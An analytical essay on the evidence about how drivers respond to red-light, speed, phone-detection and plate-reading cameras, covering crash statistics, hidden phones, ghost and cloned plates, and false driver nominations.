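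But those roads got cameras because they had more crashes, 0.84 a month compared with 0.68 on the other approaches. Some of that gap was probably due to chance, and the baseline included 2003, a bad year for crashes. Stein had warned Houston's police chief in 2006 against choosing sites from the 2003 data alone. Gallagher and Fisher also found a fall of about 30% when they applied their model to the cameras' installation instead of their removal.

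They then simulated 1,000 junctions and gave pretend cameras to the 50 with the most crashes. Compared with the next 50, the pretend cameras appeared to cut crashes by 39% to 58%.

Traffic engineers know about this problem, and usually deal with it by a method called empirical Bayes. They estimate a junction's normal number of crashes as

$$wP + (1-w)K,$$

where $K$ is the number that actually happened, $P$ is the number predicted from similar junctions without cameras, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. If a junction had 30 crashes, the prediction was 10 and the weight is 0.05, the estimate is 29. Gallagher and Fisher object that so small a weight leaves nearly all the bad luck in. They found weights of 0.03 to 0.06 in one study that credited Houston's cameras with a 37% fall in crashes.

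This objection goes too far. The method gives the prediction little weight when junctions differ a lot in ways the prediction misses, and in that case most of the excess is permanent. If crashes happen independently, chance typically moves a count of 30 up or down by five or six, so it is unlikely to account for an excess of 20. In Gallagher and Fisher's simulation, everything that traffic volume didn't explain was random and independent each year, which the method isn't built to handle. Real junctions presumably fall between these two cases, so empirical Bayes studies probably overstate the benefit of cameras, but by less than the simulation suggests.

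The Federal Highway Administration's 2005 study used empirical Bayes to analyse 132 camera junctions in seven US cities and counties. It found 379 (24.6%) fewer right-angle crashes than expected and 375 (14.9%) more rear-end crashes. Gallagher and Fisher later found almost exactly the same offset in Houston.

The largest review, *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* (Cohn, Kakar and colleagues, 2020), pools results from 38 studies, mostly American and Australian. It was published by the Campbell Collaboration, which produces systematic reviews of social policy. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

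| Type of crash | Change with cameras | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | −2% | −9% to +7% |
| All injury crashes | −20% | −32% to −5% |
| Right-angle crashes | −24% | −45% to −10% |
| Rear-end crashes | +19% | +9% to +31% |

The first row is consistent with the Houston findings, and the second is the best evidence for the cameras. But results varied widely among the studies behind the injury figure. The American studies showed a fall of 19% that was not statistically significant, while the Australian studies more consistently pointed to a fall of about 15%. Only five of the 38 studies had a low risk of bias on every measure, and studies that controlled better for other influences found no significant fall in right-angle crashes. The review's search ended in June 2015, so it doesn't include the Houston referendum paper.

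*Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, a 2022 overview, cites an even less favourable meta-analysis by Erke, in which right-angle collisions fell by only about 10% and rear-end collisions rose by 40%.

Newer evidence comes from Dayton, Ohio, where the cameras went off in 2015, on in 2018 and off again in 2019 because of court rulings and state laws. *Effects of Speed Cameras on Intersection Accidents* (Willardsen, 2021) found that the red-light cameras had no effect on any outcome. This adds little to the evidence from Houston, because Dayton had only two junctions with fixed red-light cameras.

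Accidents were about 18.5% lower at three junctions where Dayton had speed cameras, usually within 500 feet. This may be because slower drivers face a shorter dilemma zone. By the stopping formula, a driver going 15 m/s instead of 20 needs about 53 m to stop and travels 50 m during a 3.3-second yellow, so the zone shrinks from 21 m to 3 m. A speed camera before the junction also gives drivers no reason to brake suddenly at yellow, as long as they don't speed up again after passing it.

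*Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety* (Cheng, Dong and Pang, 2025) describes the evidence on traffic cameras of all kinds as mixed but mostly positive.

### Weighting crashes by severity

A crash count gives a dented bumper the same weight as a high-speed side-on collision. In Houston before the cameras, about 13% of angle collisions at junctions caused a non-fatal injury at least serious enough for police to see, compared with 7% of other collisions. A camera could therefore prevent injuries without changing the number of crashes.

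Suppose a group of junctions has 100 crashes a year, 32 of them angle collisions, the usual share at Houston junctions. If removing the cameras had the effects found in the referendum study, there would be about 8 more angle collisions and 13 fewer crashes of other types. Total crashes would fall by nearly 5%, but at the injury rates above, injury crashes would rise very slightly, from about 8.9 to 9.1.

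Weighting crashes by cost matters much more in the seven-jurisdiction study. Based on the Federal Highway Administration's cost totals, each right-angle crash prevented saved about $49,000, while each extra rear-end crash cost about $16,000. Although the cameras prevented 379 right-angle crashes and added 375 rear-end crashes, they therefore produced a net benefit of $39,000 per junction per year. Excluding crashes with only property damage, which some places under-report, raised that benefit to $50,000.

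Whether a camera helps is likely to depend on the junction's mix of crashes. Suppose a camera cuts right-angle crashes by 24.6% and increases rear-end crashes by 14.9% at every junction. If all crashes count equally, it does more good than harm only at junctions with fewer than about 1.7 rear-end crashes for every right-angle crash (0.246 divided by 0.149). The junctions in the study averaged 1.6, which is why the two effects roughly cancelled out. If a right-angle crash counts three times as much, the break-even ratio is about five. The agency advises choosing junctions with many right-angle crashes and few rear-end ones. Despite his findings, Gallagher told Morel that cameras could work at junctions where the rate of side-on collisions is high year after year.

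The weights are not very reliable. Police at the scene often record a "possible injury" that turns out to be expensive whiplash, and in the federal data some of these rear-end crashes cost more on average than crashes with visible injuries. The agency responded by assigning the same cost to all injury crashes of the same type, so its figures can't show whether cameras prevent the worst crashes.

Gallagher and Fisher directly measured the change in injuries at each level of severity, and valued a death at $8.86 million and an incapacitating injury at about $1 million. Their best estimate is that Houston's cameras increased the total cost of injuries and damage by 14%. The cameras would have had to reduce that total by at least 16% to make up for their running costs and the time drivers spent waiting at red lights.

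Morel therefore describes the programme as a net negative for the city. But the 90% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction to a 48% increase, so it is still just about possible that the programme was worth its cost. Serious injuries at the 32 junctions are too rare to settle the question.

### Bad timing and longer yellows

Drivers who brake hard at a red-light camera aren't deceiving anyone, because they do stop, as the law requires. The cameras still seem to produce a good deal of gaming, since drivers run far fewer red lights while total crashes hardly change.

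It makes more sense to judge braking by how far the driver was from the junction when the light turned yellow. A driver 120 m away who stops because of the camera is complying fully, and the junction is safer for it. A driver 75 m away with a 3.3-second yellow is also complying, but the signal left no comfortable way to do so, which is the fault of whoever set the timing. A driver 50 m away who brakes hard gains nothing, even legally, because the car would have reached the junction before the light turned red.

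Lengthening the yellow from 3.3 to 4.3 seconds removes the dilemma zone for a typical driver at 20 m/s. It also delays the cross traffic's green by a second if the rest of the sequence stays the same. Anyone who still runs the red at that speed had room to stop, so a violation becomes a better sign of dangerous driving.

Drivers can adapt to a longer yellow as well. Someone who used to risk arriving a second late could learn the new timing and take the same risk from 107 m away instead of 86 m. If everyone did this, red-light running would return to its old level. But these drivers could have stopped comfortably, so fining them would be much easier to justify.

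No single yellow duration suits every driver. On a wet road where a driver can brake at only 2 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 120 m, and a 4.3-second yellow leaves a dilemma zone of 33 m. A driver doing 25 m/s on a dry road faces a 21 m dilemma zone with the same yellow. A six-second yellow, the top of the range in US federal guidance, would eliminate both dilemma zones, but typical drivers between 87 m and 120 m away could then either stop or go. A driver who stops may be hit from behind by one who expected to go.

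Some indirect evidence suggests that signal timing affects how well cameras work. The Federal Highway Administration found larger benefits at junctions with a shorter gap between one road's green and the next (the yellow plus any time when all the lights are red). Cameras may have partly made up for yellows that were too short. If so, retiming the lights might have achieved some of the same benefit without fines or hard braking. The comparison can't establish this, because junctions with short gaps may differ in other ways.

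The UK's College of Policing, summarizing Cohn and colleagues' review, lists signal timing among the factors that could change the effect of cameras, but notes that the studies didn't test it. Checking the length of the yellow light against the formula before installing a camera would be cheap, although a city that depends on ticket revenue has a reason not to lengthen the yellow.

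## Hiding phones from cameras and police

Until 2019, Australian police could fine a driver for holding a phone only if an officer saw it (*The testing and evaluation of a vision based automatic detection system*, 2019). Many drivers responded by holding the phone out of sight, which may be more dangerous than holding it in plain view. Several Australian states now use cameras that photograph the inside of the car from above, so a phone held low is much harder to hide.

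### How the cameras work

The cameras stand on gantries or trailers and photograph the driver through the windscreen. According to the Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*, they take several images of every passing vehicle, covering the number plate and the front seats. Image-classification software then checks for a phone in use or a seatbelt not worn. If it finds a possible offence, a person reviews the images. Otherwise, the system deletes them.

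*Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), a report by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office, describes the state's several rounds of human review. An employee of the contractor, Jenoptik, looks at each image first, and a team leader checks that the camera was in the right place. Two more employees then judge the image independently, and the police make the final decision. For every 1,000 vehicles photographed between July 2023 and September 2025, the software passed 147 images to reviewers, the reviewers passed seven to the police, and the police issued six fines. About 45% of the fines were for phones and the rest for seatbelts.

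So only about one flagged image in 25 led to a fine, and Queensland's ratio is similar. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the state's software sent 2.7 million assessments to human reviewers in 2024, and iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports 114,000 fines. The reviewers protect drivers who were holding something else, such as a wallet. They can't catch phones that the software misses, because the system deletes those images. A change in the software's settings could therefore change the number of detections even if drivers behaved as before.

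### Detections after the cameras arrived

South Australia switched on cameras at five signposted sites in Adelaide in June 2024. South Australia Police's *Mobile phone detection camera three-month expiation update* (2024) counts 68,252 warnings in the first three months and 28,120 fines in the next three. (A later police release put the warnings at 64,454.)

The fall looks even larger compared with the rates from before the launch. Department for Infrastructure and Transport's *Distracted drivers on notice as phone detection testing begins* (2024) covers a single-lane trial, and CarExpert's *South Australia's distracted driving problem laid bare by new cameras* gives figures for the later testing. The rates from around the time fines began come from South Australia Police's *Mobile phone detection cameras making their mark* (2024).

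| Period | Detections | Vehicles | Rate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023, one lane | 4,955 | 415,805 | 1.19% | None |
| Testing before June 2024 | 71,044 | 6,794,050 | 1.05% | None |
| Last 30 days of warnings | – | – | 0.42% | Letter |
| First month of fines | 10,319 | 4,507,577 | 0.23% | Fine |
| First three months of fines | 28,120 | Over 14 million | About 0.20% | Fine |

Most of the fall in phone detections came before the fines began. The Premier of South Australia's *Mobile phone use by drivers down with new cameras* reports that detections fell from about 1,300 a day in June to about 350 a day by 19 September, when the fines began. Detections averaged 344 a day in the first month of fines. Drivers knew that the fines were coming, though, so the threat may have caused some of the earlier fall.

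Drivers may also have learned where the cameras were. CarExpert's *Phone addicted motorist racks up 41 offences in six months* points out that navigation apps warn of the fixed sites, so the figures may not reflect any change in behaviour elsewhere. Putting a phone down for a few hundred metres is even easier than slowing down for a speed camera. But in the first three months of fines, 319 drivers received at least four notices each, and one received 41. Notices take time to arrive, so some of these drivers had probably offended several times before they received the first one.

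New South Wales has the longest record. In a six-month pilot in 2019, cameras caught more than 100,000 drivers among 8.5 million vehicles, or about one in 85, according to Western Sydney Business Access' *Crackdown on illegal mobile phone use*. In the first week of the full programme that December, they caught about one in 234, based on the counts in The New Daily's *Mobile phone detection cameras nab thousands in first week* (2019). Shepparton News reported a rate of one in 1,200 by 2025. The state uses transportable cameras as well as fixed ones, so drivers learning the camera sites is a less convincing explanation for the decline there.

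Prime Mover's *Extended NSW camera capabilities go live this weekend* (2026) reports that ten transportable cameras in New South Wales would start checking both directions of traffic on single-lane roads in March 2026. This alone could increase the number of fines, so fines per vehicle checked will be a better measure than total fines.

Victoria's results are less impressive. The share of road users whom cameras caught breaking the phone or seatbelt laws fell from 0.69% in mid-2023 to 0.47% two years later. Under the business case's forecast, the rate would have halved about every 12 months, to about 0.17%. In surveys, the share of drivers who admitted using a phone was 52% in both 2022 and 2024. Both sets of figures can be right, because a driver who went from texting every day to once a month would still count as a phone user. But there is no sign in the surveys that many drivers have stopped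 using their phones altogether.

For *The effectiveness of introducing detection cameras on compliance with mobile phone and seatbelt laws* (2018), Alghnam, Towhari and colleagues had two people watch traffic in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, rather than rely on the cameras' own counts. The observers recorded 1,700 drivers at four highway sites and nine junctions before the cameras were introduced, and another 1,700 about a month after fines began. Phone use fell from 13.8% to 9.9% overall. On highways it fell from 15.1% to 9.3%, while the fall at junctions, from 12.7% to 10.4%, was not statistically significant.

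Seatbelt use rose from 34% to 76% over the same period, with the same cameras and $40 fine. One reason for the difference may be that a driver only has to put a belt on once, while each new message is another temptation to pick up the phone. Phones are also easier to hide, and the observers counted any driver who hid one from them as having stopped. The study had no comparison city, so other road safety measures may have contributed to both changes.

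### Holding the phone low

Many drivers admit they would hide their phones from police. *Risk factors of mobile phone use while driving in Queensland* (Oviedo-Trespalacios, King and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 484 drivers online, before the state had phone cameras. 77% said that if they texted or browsed while driving, they would be likely to keep the phone low to avoid the police, and 72% said the same about talking on the phone. Around 70% said they would also look out for police.

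Those percentages don't mean that three quarters of Queensland drivers hide phones. Everyone answered the question, but only about half reported texting, browsing or taking a long look at a phone on a typical day, so many were presumably describing what they would do. The sample was also young (half were 25 or under) and 65% female. Keeping the phone low included leaving it on the passenger seat. People may also misremember what they do, or play down an offence even in an anonymous survey.

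Young drivers who hide their phones also tend to use them more. Truelove, Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues (2021), in *Sanctions or crashes?*, held focus groups with 60 drivers aged 17 to 25, who said that seeing police deterred them but that evading detection was easy. A survey of 192 young drivers, repeated three months later, suggested that concealing the phone increased how often they read messages. Hiding the phone may have this effect because drivers feel safe from a fine, but those who already read a lot of messages also have more reason to learn how to hide it.

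The same problem affects a larger survey. In *External and internal influences on mobile phone use while driving*, Truelove, Watson-Brown and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2023) surveyed 866 Queensland drivers while the state was testing phone cameras and sending warnings. Drivers who thought they were likely to be caught used their phones slightly less, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for other factors. Having escaped punishment was by far the strongest predictor of phone use, partly by definition, because a driver who never uses a phone while driving has no punishment to escape.

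Police also think higher fines may lead drivers to conceal their phones more, according to *The missing piece in deterring phone use while driving* (Truelove, Mills and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026), a study based on interviews with 26 Queensland officers. Officers see many drivers, but they can't know how many phones they miss.

### Whether a hidden phone is more dangerous

Turnbull, Khanal and Dakin (2021), in *The effect of cellphone position on driving and gaze behaviour*, compared phone positions in a virtual reality simulator. Thirty people aged 20 to 28 each completed three seven-minute drives in random order: one with no phone, one with a phone on the windscreen and one with a phone at lap level. In each drive, they answered ten two-digit addition problems aloud. They read the problems as simulated text messages in the drives with a phone and heard them in the drive without one. The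 headset tracked their eyes.

| Median per drive | Windscreen phone | Lap phone |
|---|---|---|
| Glances at the phone | 89 | 41 |
| Share of time looking at the phone | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| Length of a glance | 0.18 s | 0.15 s |
| Delay before looking at a new message | 0.09 s | 0.41 s |
| Share of time looking through the windscreen | 80.4% | 81.7% |

Drivers controlled the car worse with the phone on their lap than with it on the windscreen. Their lane position varied more, and they spent more time outside the lane. Their speed also changed more after a message arrived, differing from its previous trend by an average of 6.1 km/h with the lap phone and 3.4 km/h with the windscreen phone. But they looked at the lap phone less than half as often, waited longer before looking, and spent no less time watching the road. They also spotted about the same share of the model kiwis that the researchers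 had placed along the roadside.

Comparisons with the drive without a phone are harder to interpret. Drivers went about 6 km/h faster with a phone in either position, but they also kept to their lane better. They made more mistakes on the spoken sums, so having to remember those sums may itself have been a distraction.

The experiment probably understates the danger of texting from the lap. Drivers looked at the phone for about seven seconds in total to read ten short sums, and they didn't have to hold it or type. The road had no other traffic, so nothing could pull out while a driver was looking down. Turnbull and colleagues compared the lap phone with one in a fixed mount, but a driver hiding a phone from police might otherwise have held it at the steering wheel. On this evidence, a low phone makes each glance more dangerous, but drivers may partly compensate by glancing less.

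### The texting bans

In 2010 the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a research body funded by insurers, studied collision claims in four US states that had banned texting at the wheel. Claims rose in three of them. HLDI attributed this to drivers moving their phones down and out of sight, which took their eyes further from the road. That explanation is plausible, but HLDI had no data on where drivers held their phones.

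Hiding phones would have to make texting much more dangerous to outweigh even a modest fall in phone use. Suppose a ban makes 30% of texting drivers stop and the other 70% start hiding their phones. The total risk still falls unless hiding makes texting more than 1.43 times as dangerous (1 divided by 0.7). If only half of the remaining drivers start hiding their phones, the threshold rises to 1.86 times. Nobody has measured on real roads how much more dangerous hiding a phone makes texting.

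Later evidence on hand-held bans points to other explanations. *Bans reduce phone use, but what about crashes?* (2014), from HLDI's sister organisation IIHS, reports that bans cut hand-held conversations by an estimated 24% to 76%, based on roadside counts up to seven years later. Yet a 2009 HLDI study found no effect on insurance claims. Police crackdowns in Hartford and Syracuse in 2010 and 2011 also reduced phone use. In Hartford, the number of drivers holding a phone to their ear dropped by 57%, compared with 15% in nearby cities. But claims in Hartford and Syracuse didn't fall relative to comparison areas.

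Hiding can't easily explain these results, because a phone at the ear is hard to hide. IIHS suggests that drivers may have switched to hands-free calls, which can still distract them, or found other distractions. IIHS found mixed results on crashes across 11 studies of bans, though Alghnam and colleagues cite American research that linked phone laws to about 8% fewer fatal crashes.

### What an overhead camera changes

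A patrol officer beside the road may not see a phone in a driver's lap, but a camera looking down through the windscreen often can. The Queensland Government's *Transport Legislation (Distracted Driver and Other Matters) Amendment Regulation 2021* (2021) made it an offence for drivers to rest a phone on any part of their body, partly to help with camera enforcement. South Australian police also fine drivers for having a phone on their leg.

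This doesn't quite remove the gain from hiding. Let $p_v$ be the chance that an officer catches a driver with a visible phone and $p_h$ the smaller chance with a hidden one. If a camera has the same chance $c$ of catching either, then hiding the phone saves the driver roughly

$$(p_v+c)F-(p_h+c)F=(p_v-p_h)F$$

in expected fines. The camera cancels out, so hiding helps against officers exactly as much as before. But the camera makes hidden phone use more expensive, and some drivers will stop because of that.

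Suppose texting on a trip is worth A$3 to a driver, and the awkwardness of hiding the phone costs A$2. An officer would catch a visible phone on one trip in 200 and a hidden one on one trip in 2,000. (These figures are invented, but the fines below are Queensland's before and after an increase.) With a A$400 fine, texting openly costs A$2 a trip on average and hiding the phone costs A$2.20, so the driver texts openly. With a A$1,000 fine, the costs are A$5 and A$2.50, so the driver starts hiding the phone, much as the Queensland officers feared. If cameras also catch either kind of use on one trip in 200, hiding the phone costs A$7.50 and texting openly costs even more, so the driver stops texting.

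As with speed cameras, this only works if drivers can't tell where the cameras are, and South Australia's first five sites all had warning signs. In *Mobile phone detection cameras in South Australia*, Thompson and Wundersitz (2024) recommended more cameras, including relocatable ones, to make drivers think they were more likely to be caught. South Australia has since planned more fixed sites, including two due to start operating by mid-2026.

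### Evidence that could settle the question

Researchers would need to measure how long drivers look away from the road over whole trips. They could put cameras in volunteers' cars to record gaze and phone position before and after enforcement reaches an area, and make the same recordings in areas without it. If drivers just put their phones down near cameras, phone use would fall there and nowhere else. If they were hiding their phones, more of the remaining glances would go to the lap, and total time looking away could stay the same or rise while detections fell.

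Crashes are harder to study. VAGO criticises Victoria for having no baseline count of crashes caused by phones, and police records often don't show whether a driver was using one. Researchers could instead compare all serious crashes, phone-related or not, in areas that get cameras early with those in areas that get them later, as Tang did for speed cameras. Choosing the early areas at random would make the comparison much stronger.

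The effect may be small and therefore hard to detect. Research behind Victoria's business case suggested that a large rollout could prevent up to 95 crashes a year. Deaths alone would be a poor guide, because a 5% reduction would be only about 15 deaths a year, and chance could easily produce a larger change, such as the rise in Victoria's road deaths from 266 in the year before full enforcement to 295 two years later. A convincing study would need to include serious injuries and probably combine data from several states. Victoria's evaluation of crashes is due in May 2027.

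## Unreadable plates and penalties passed to other drivers

Drivers who slow for a camera or put down a phone at least stop offending for a moment, but those who use ghost plates or falsely name someone else as the driver offend in view of the camera and avoid the penalty.

| Response | What the authorities have to go on | Who gets the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unreadable plate | An offence but no registration | Nobody |
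| Unregistered plate | A registration with no owner on record | Nobody |
| Cloned plate, copied from another car | The other car's registration | An innocent owner |
| False nomination | The right car but the wrong driver | The person named |

### Rejected plates in New York

New York City has unusually good figures on unreadable plates, because its camera contractor, Verra, gives a reason each time it rejects a speeding event. Auditors for the New York City Comptroller reviewed the reasons from January 2019 to June 2023. In the first half of 2023, Verra rejected 748,468 events because the plate was missing or temporary, and roughly 330,000 more because something blocked the camera's view of the plate or the vehicle. Together, these made up about half of all its rejections.

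Streetsblog's *The Speeding Situation in New York City Is Even Worse Than It Seems* puts the combined figure at 22% of the speeding that the cameras caught, but it overstates the finding when it attributes all of this to obscured and defaced plates and describes it as more than one vehicle in five. A temporary plate can be legal, and the second category includes plates hidden behind another vehicle. The 22% is also a share of speeding events, not of vehicles. If cars with unusable plates sped past cameras ten times as often as other cars, they could account for 22% of the speeding while making up fewer than 3% of cars.

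Rejections for missing or temporary plates grew almost 55-fold (by 5,356%) over the four and a half years. Much of that growth came from the programme getting bigger. The 2019 expansion raised the legal limit from 140 school zones to 750, and in August 2022 the cameras' operating hours rose from 80 a week to 168. Those two changes alone could have multiplied rejections by about 11. By this crude calculation, they leave a roughly fivefold increase unexplained.

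Verra's mistakes don't seem to explain the plate figures. None of the 12 rejections that the auditors judged clearly wrong was in a plate category. Five involved garbage trucks that Verra had rejected under bus-lane rules, and four involved vehicles that it had recorded as not being there. But the auditors warn against projecting their small sample onto the whole programme. Verra also deleted the underlying data after 45 days, and its contract didn't give the city access to the images, so officials couldn't check how many drivers had hidden their plates on purpose.

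The city has published data on unreadable plates since 2024 under a local law, according to reports.jehiah.cz's *NYC DOT Rejected Speed Camera + Red Light Violations*. The share of unreadable plates fell from about 22% in July 2024 to under 14% in December 2025, which Streetsblog attributes to newer, more capable cameras. The state also caught thousands of cars in more than 100 unannounced operations at bridges and tunnels over two years.

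A better camera can read a dirty or partly covered plate, but not a missing one. The improvement therefore suggests that many of the earlier failures involved plates that were still on the car, unless the police operations led many drivers to go back to legal plates. Either way, more than one speeding event in eight may still go unpunished because of the plate. That figure excludes readable plates that belong to a different car.

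### Readable plates on the wrong car

In March and April 2025, investigators for the New York City Council walked 50 blocks and checked the plates of more than 3,500 parked vehicles. Of these vehicles, 768 had no New York plate. That group included 126 with a plate that was unregistered or belonged to a different vehicle, 64 with no plate, and 48 with temporary or dealer plates from other states.

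That comes to about 7% of all the vehicles surveyed. The figure can't be applied to the whole city, because the Council picked ten police precincts where a high share of summonses went to out-of-state plates. Even in these precincts, 73 of the 242 vehicles without New York plates in the Bronx had a mismatched, unregistered or missing plate, compared with one of 73 in Manhattan. The survey may also have missed some cases, because its published counts don't cover copied New York plates.

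Vehicles with mismatched plates had 49% more school-zone speeding violations than vehicles whose out-of-state plates were in order. Their owners had paid only 16% of their fines, compared with 63% for the other group. This may well be a sign of worse driving, as the Council believes, but violations are recorded by plate, so a plate used on two cars has tickets from both.

Cloning a plate is worse than hiding one in that another driver gets the blame. RAC's *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality, putting national security at risk*, a release from a British motoring organisation, describes innocent owners who have faced fines, debt collection and sometimes a police investigation. London councils recorded 22,450 cases in 2021 and 36,794 in 2023, according to BBC figures cited in Regtransfers' *UK's flawed number plates system "a threat to national security"*, an article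 by a company that sells plates.

National figures are much lower. *Vehicle Number Plates* (Lightwood, 2025), a parliamentary answer by a junior transport minister, reports that the number of people who told the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) about letters or penalties for vehicle use they didn't recognise rose from 7,377 in 2020 to 10,461 in 2024. The minister stressed that these weren't confirmed cases of cloning, since some came from typing errors. One city can hardly have more cloned plates than the whole country, so most victims presumably complain to whoever sent the fine and never contact the DVLA.

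Cameras misread plates too. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Letter to the Secretary of State for Transport* (2023) calculates that even 97% accuracy would mean up to 2.4 million wrong readings a day across Britain's ANPR network. Human checks should catch many of these before anyone gets a fine. But when an owner says "that wasn't my car", the authority has to work out whether the plate was cloned, the camera misread it, or the owner is lying.

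### Britain's one in 15

British reports often state that as many as one in 15 vehicles may have plates that defeat ANPR cameras. The figure appears in *Ghosts on the road* (2025), the report of an inquiry by the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Transport Safety, an informal group of MPs and peers. The inquiry's funders were the RAC, the British Number Plate Manufacturers Association (BNMA) and the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers.

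The estimate seems to come from a single stretch of road. Chapman (2023), in *Mr Loophole issues urgent warning over ‘foolish’ number plate offence*, reported on an investigation by Tony Porter, a former surveillance camera commissioner. A camera on a dual carriageway in Gatwick had checked 683 plates, and 41 of them had some kind of anti-ANPR material. That is 6%, or one in 17. Highways News' *“Two million” doctoring number plates to avoid ULEZ* shows how quickly the result became a national figure. (ULEZ is London's charging zone for more polluting vehicles.)

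With a sample of 683, sampling error alone means the true share at that spot could be anywhere from about 4% to 8%. The choice of place matters more, because a road near a major airport like Gatwick might have far more altered plates than most roads do. The parliamentary group heard evidence that taxi drivers tamper with plates to avoid drop-off charges. People have repeated the figure for three years, most recently Jervis in *New AI ANPR camera tech exposes UK 'ghost' number plate epidemic*, with no sign of a larger survey behind it.

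Other British figures suggest the problem is real but don't give a national rate. Regtransfers quotes the inquiry report as finding that 10% to 15% of traffic offences in London, around 13,000 a month, were rejected because of unreadable plates. Like New York's 22%, that is a share of offences, so it probably overstates the share of vehicles with unreadable plates.

In March 2023, the Metropolitan Police and Transport for London checked 1,000 vehicles with cameras that can detect ghost plates. They found non-compliant plates on 41% of the licensed taxis and private hire vehicles, according to Westminster Brief's *Number Plates Intended to Defeat Enforcement Cameras* (2026), a record of a House of Lords debate. Later checks of about 800 vehicles found 38%. The RAC release presents the fall as a sign that enforcement worked, but a three-point drop could easily be chance in samples of this size.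 A plate can also be non-compliant because of its lettering and still be readable.

Police forces have since tested more of these detectors. In Birmingham in 2025, special cameras recorded 4,335 uses of ghost plates by 2,961 vehicles in two weeks, according to Road Safety GB's *Operation Phantom exposes thousands of illegal ‘ghost plates’ in Birmingham* (2025). In September 2026, the Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team* announced money for a national policing centre whose work includes trials of goggles that reveal altered plates. Richman (2026), in *New Traffic Cameras Can Detect 'Ghost Plates' Designed To Escape The Law*, writes that the results of British camera trials seem positive so far.

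Some of the new systems also compare a car's make, model and colour with the registration record, which can expose a clone. Mandel (2026) reports in *ANPR camera manufacturer wins ‘Innovation of the Year’ at Made in Britain* that one such system found 628 suspected users of disguised plates in 14 days at a parking site. This figure comes from the manufacturer's own publicity, and some of the suspects may have been innocent. A short trial with Surrey Police is better evidence because officers stopped the cars. It led to 16 penalty notices and no known false alarms, according to Highways News' *NOW Wireless completes ‘ghost plate’ detection trial with Surrey Police*. With so few cases, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 17%.

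To estimate how common ghost plates are, the police would need to run these cameras on randomly chosen roads and count all passing traffic. The Birmingham figures don't include a traffic count, so 2,961 vehicles could be a large or tiny share of the traffic on those roads.

### Naming someone else as the driver

When the plate is legible and genuine, the owner can still pass the penalty on by naming someone else as the driver. In Queensland, the person named must hold a valid Australian licence, and a false declaration is a crime. Gauriot and Wisniewska tested whether owners name other drivers more often when the penalty is higher, using the state's reform of 1 July 2022, which added points only in the 11–12 km/h band.

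| Speed over the limit | Fine before (A$) | Fine after (A$) | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 km/h | 183 | 287 | 1 | 1 |
| 11–12 km/h | 183 | 431 | 1 | 3 |
| 13–20 km/h | 275 | 431 | 3 | 3 |
| 21–30 km/h | 459 | 646 | 4 | 4 |
| 31–40 km/h | 643 | 1,078 | 6 | 6 |
| Over 40 km/h | 1,286 | 1,653 | 8 | 8 |

Their main method, called regression discontinuity in time, looks for a sudden jump on the day of the reform. For the 150 days on either side, the model is

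$$y_i = \alpha + \beta P_i + \gamma_1 d_i + \gamma_2 d_i P_i + \delta X_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the owner transferred fine $i$ to another driver and 0 otherwise, $d_i$ is the number of days from the reform, and $P_i$ is 1 for offences after it. The controls $X_i$ include the day of the week, holidays and the driver's age. The two $\gamma$ terms let the transfer rate follow different trends before and after the reform, so $\beta$ measures only the jump at that date. The method works if nothing else that affects transfers changed abruptly on 1 July.

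Gauriot and Wisniewska expected a difference between Queensland's fixed and mobile cameras. Fixed cameras photograph the car from the front, which usually shows who is driving. Mobile cameras may photograph it from behind, so a false nomination is harder to disprove.

The results fit that expectation. Before the reform, owners transferred about 1.6% of mobile-camera fines. The rate then rose by 0.5 to 1 percentage point in the 11–12 km/h band, a relative increase of roughly 30% to 60%. Transfers did not rise significantly in the other bands or for fixed-camera fines.

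The absolute numbers are small. Owners transferred 517 of 37,681 fines in the 150 days before the reform and 621 of 30,668 in the 150 days after it. These appear to be the mobile-camera fines for this band. At the old rate, owners would have transferred about 420 of the later fines, so the reform may have led to about 200 extra transfers in five months.

The evidence for a sudden jump is weak. With the researchers' preferred window of 150 days, a jump at least this large would occur about 11% of the time if the reform had no effect (p = 0.112). The estimate is positive for nearly all windows longer than 50 days and significant for many. But when the researchers ran the same test on 20 dates between 2015 and 2019 and corrected for the number of tests, the 2022 result wasn't significant.

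The evidence for a gradual rise is stronger, and a gradual rise is more plausible because owners would have needed time to learn about the new penalties. Gauriot and Wisniewska compared drivers caught at 11–12 km/h over the limit with those caught at 9–10 km/h over, who faced higher fines but no extra points. The gap in transfers between the two groups widened after July and was statistically significant from September.

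None of this shows that the extra nominations were false. The data identify the person who finally received the fine, but not the vehicle or the owner who passed it on. A father who used to accept a A$183 fine and one point for his daughter's speeding might truthfully name her once the penalty rose to A$431 and three points. In that case, the reform would have made the records more accurate.

Fixed cameras photograph the driver, which discourages false nominations but not honest ones. If owners had become less generous, transfers should therefore have risen at fixed cameras too. Gauriot and Wisniewska describe their fixed-camera estimates as precise zeros, but for the 11–12 km/h band the estimate is a rise of 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.4. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of about 1.2, which easily includes the increase they found at mobile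 cameras. The comparison between cameras is some evidence of false nominations, but it can't rule out honest ones.

Data on the people who received the transferred fines are also inconclusive. They were about two years younger on average than other fined drivers and had slightly fewer points (1.75 compared with 1.92 after the reform). Owners might have chosen people with few points to take the blame, but parents truthfully naming adult children who had been driving would produce the same pattern. Before the reform, owners transferred 2.0% of fixed-camera fines and 1.6% of mobile-camera fines. Since fixed cameras make it harder to lie about who was driving, many of those transfers were probably honest.

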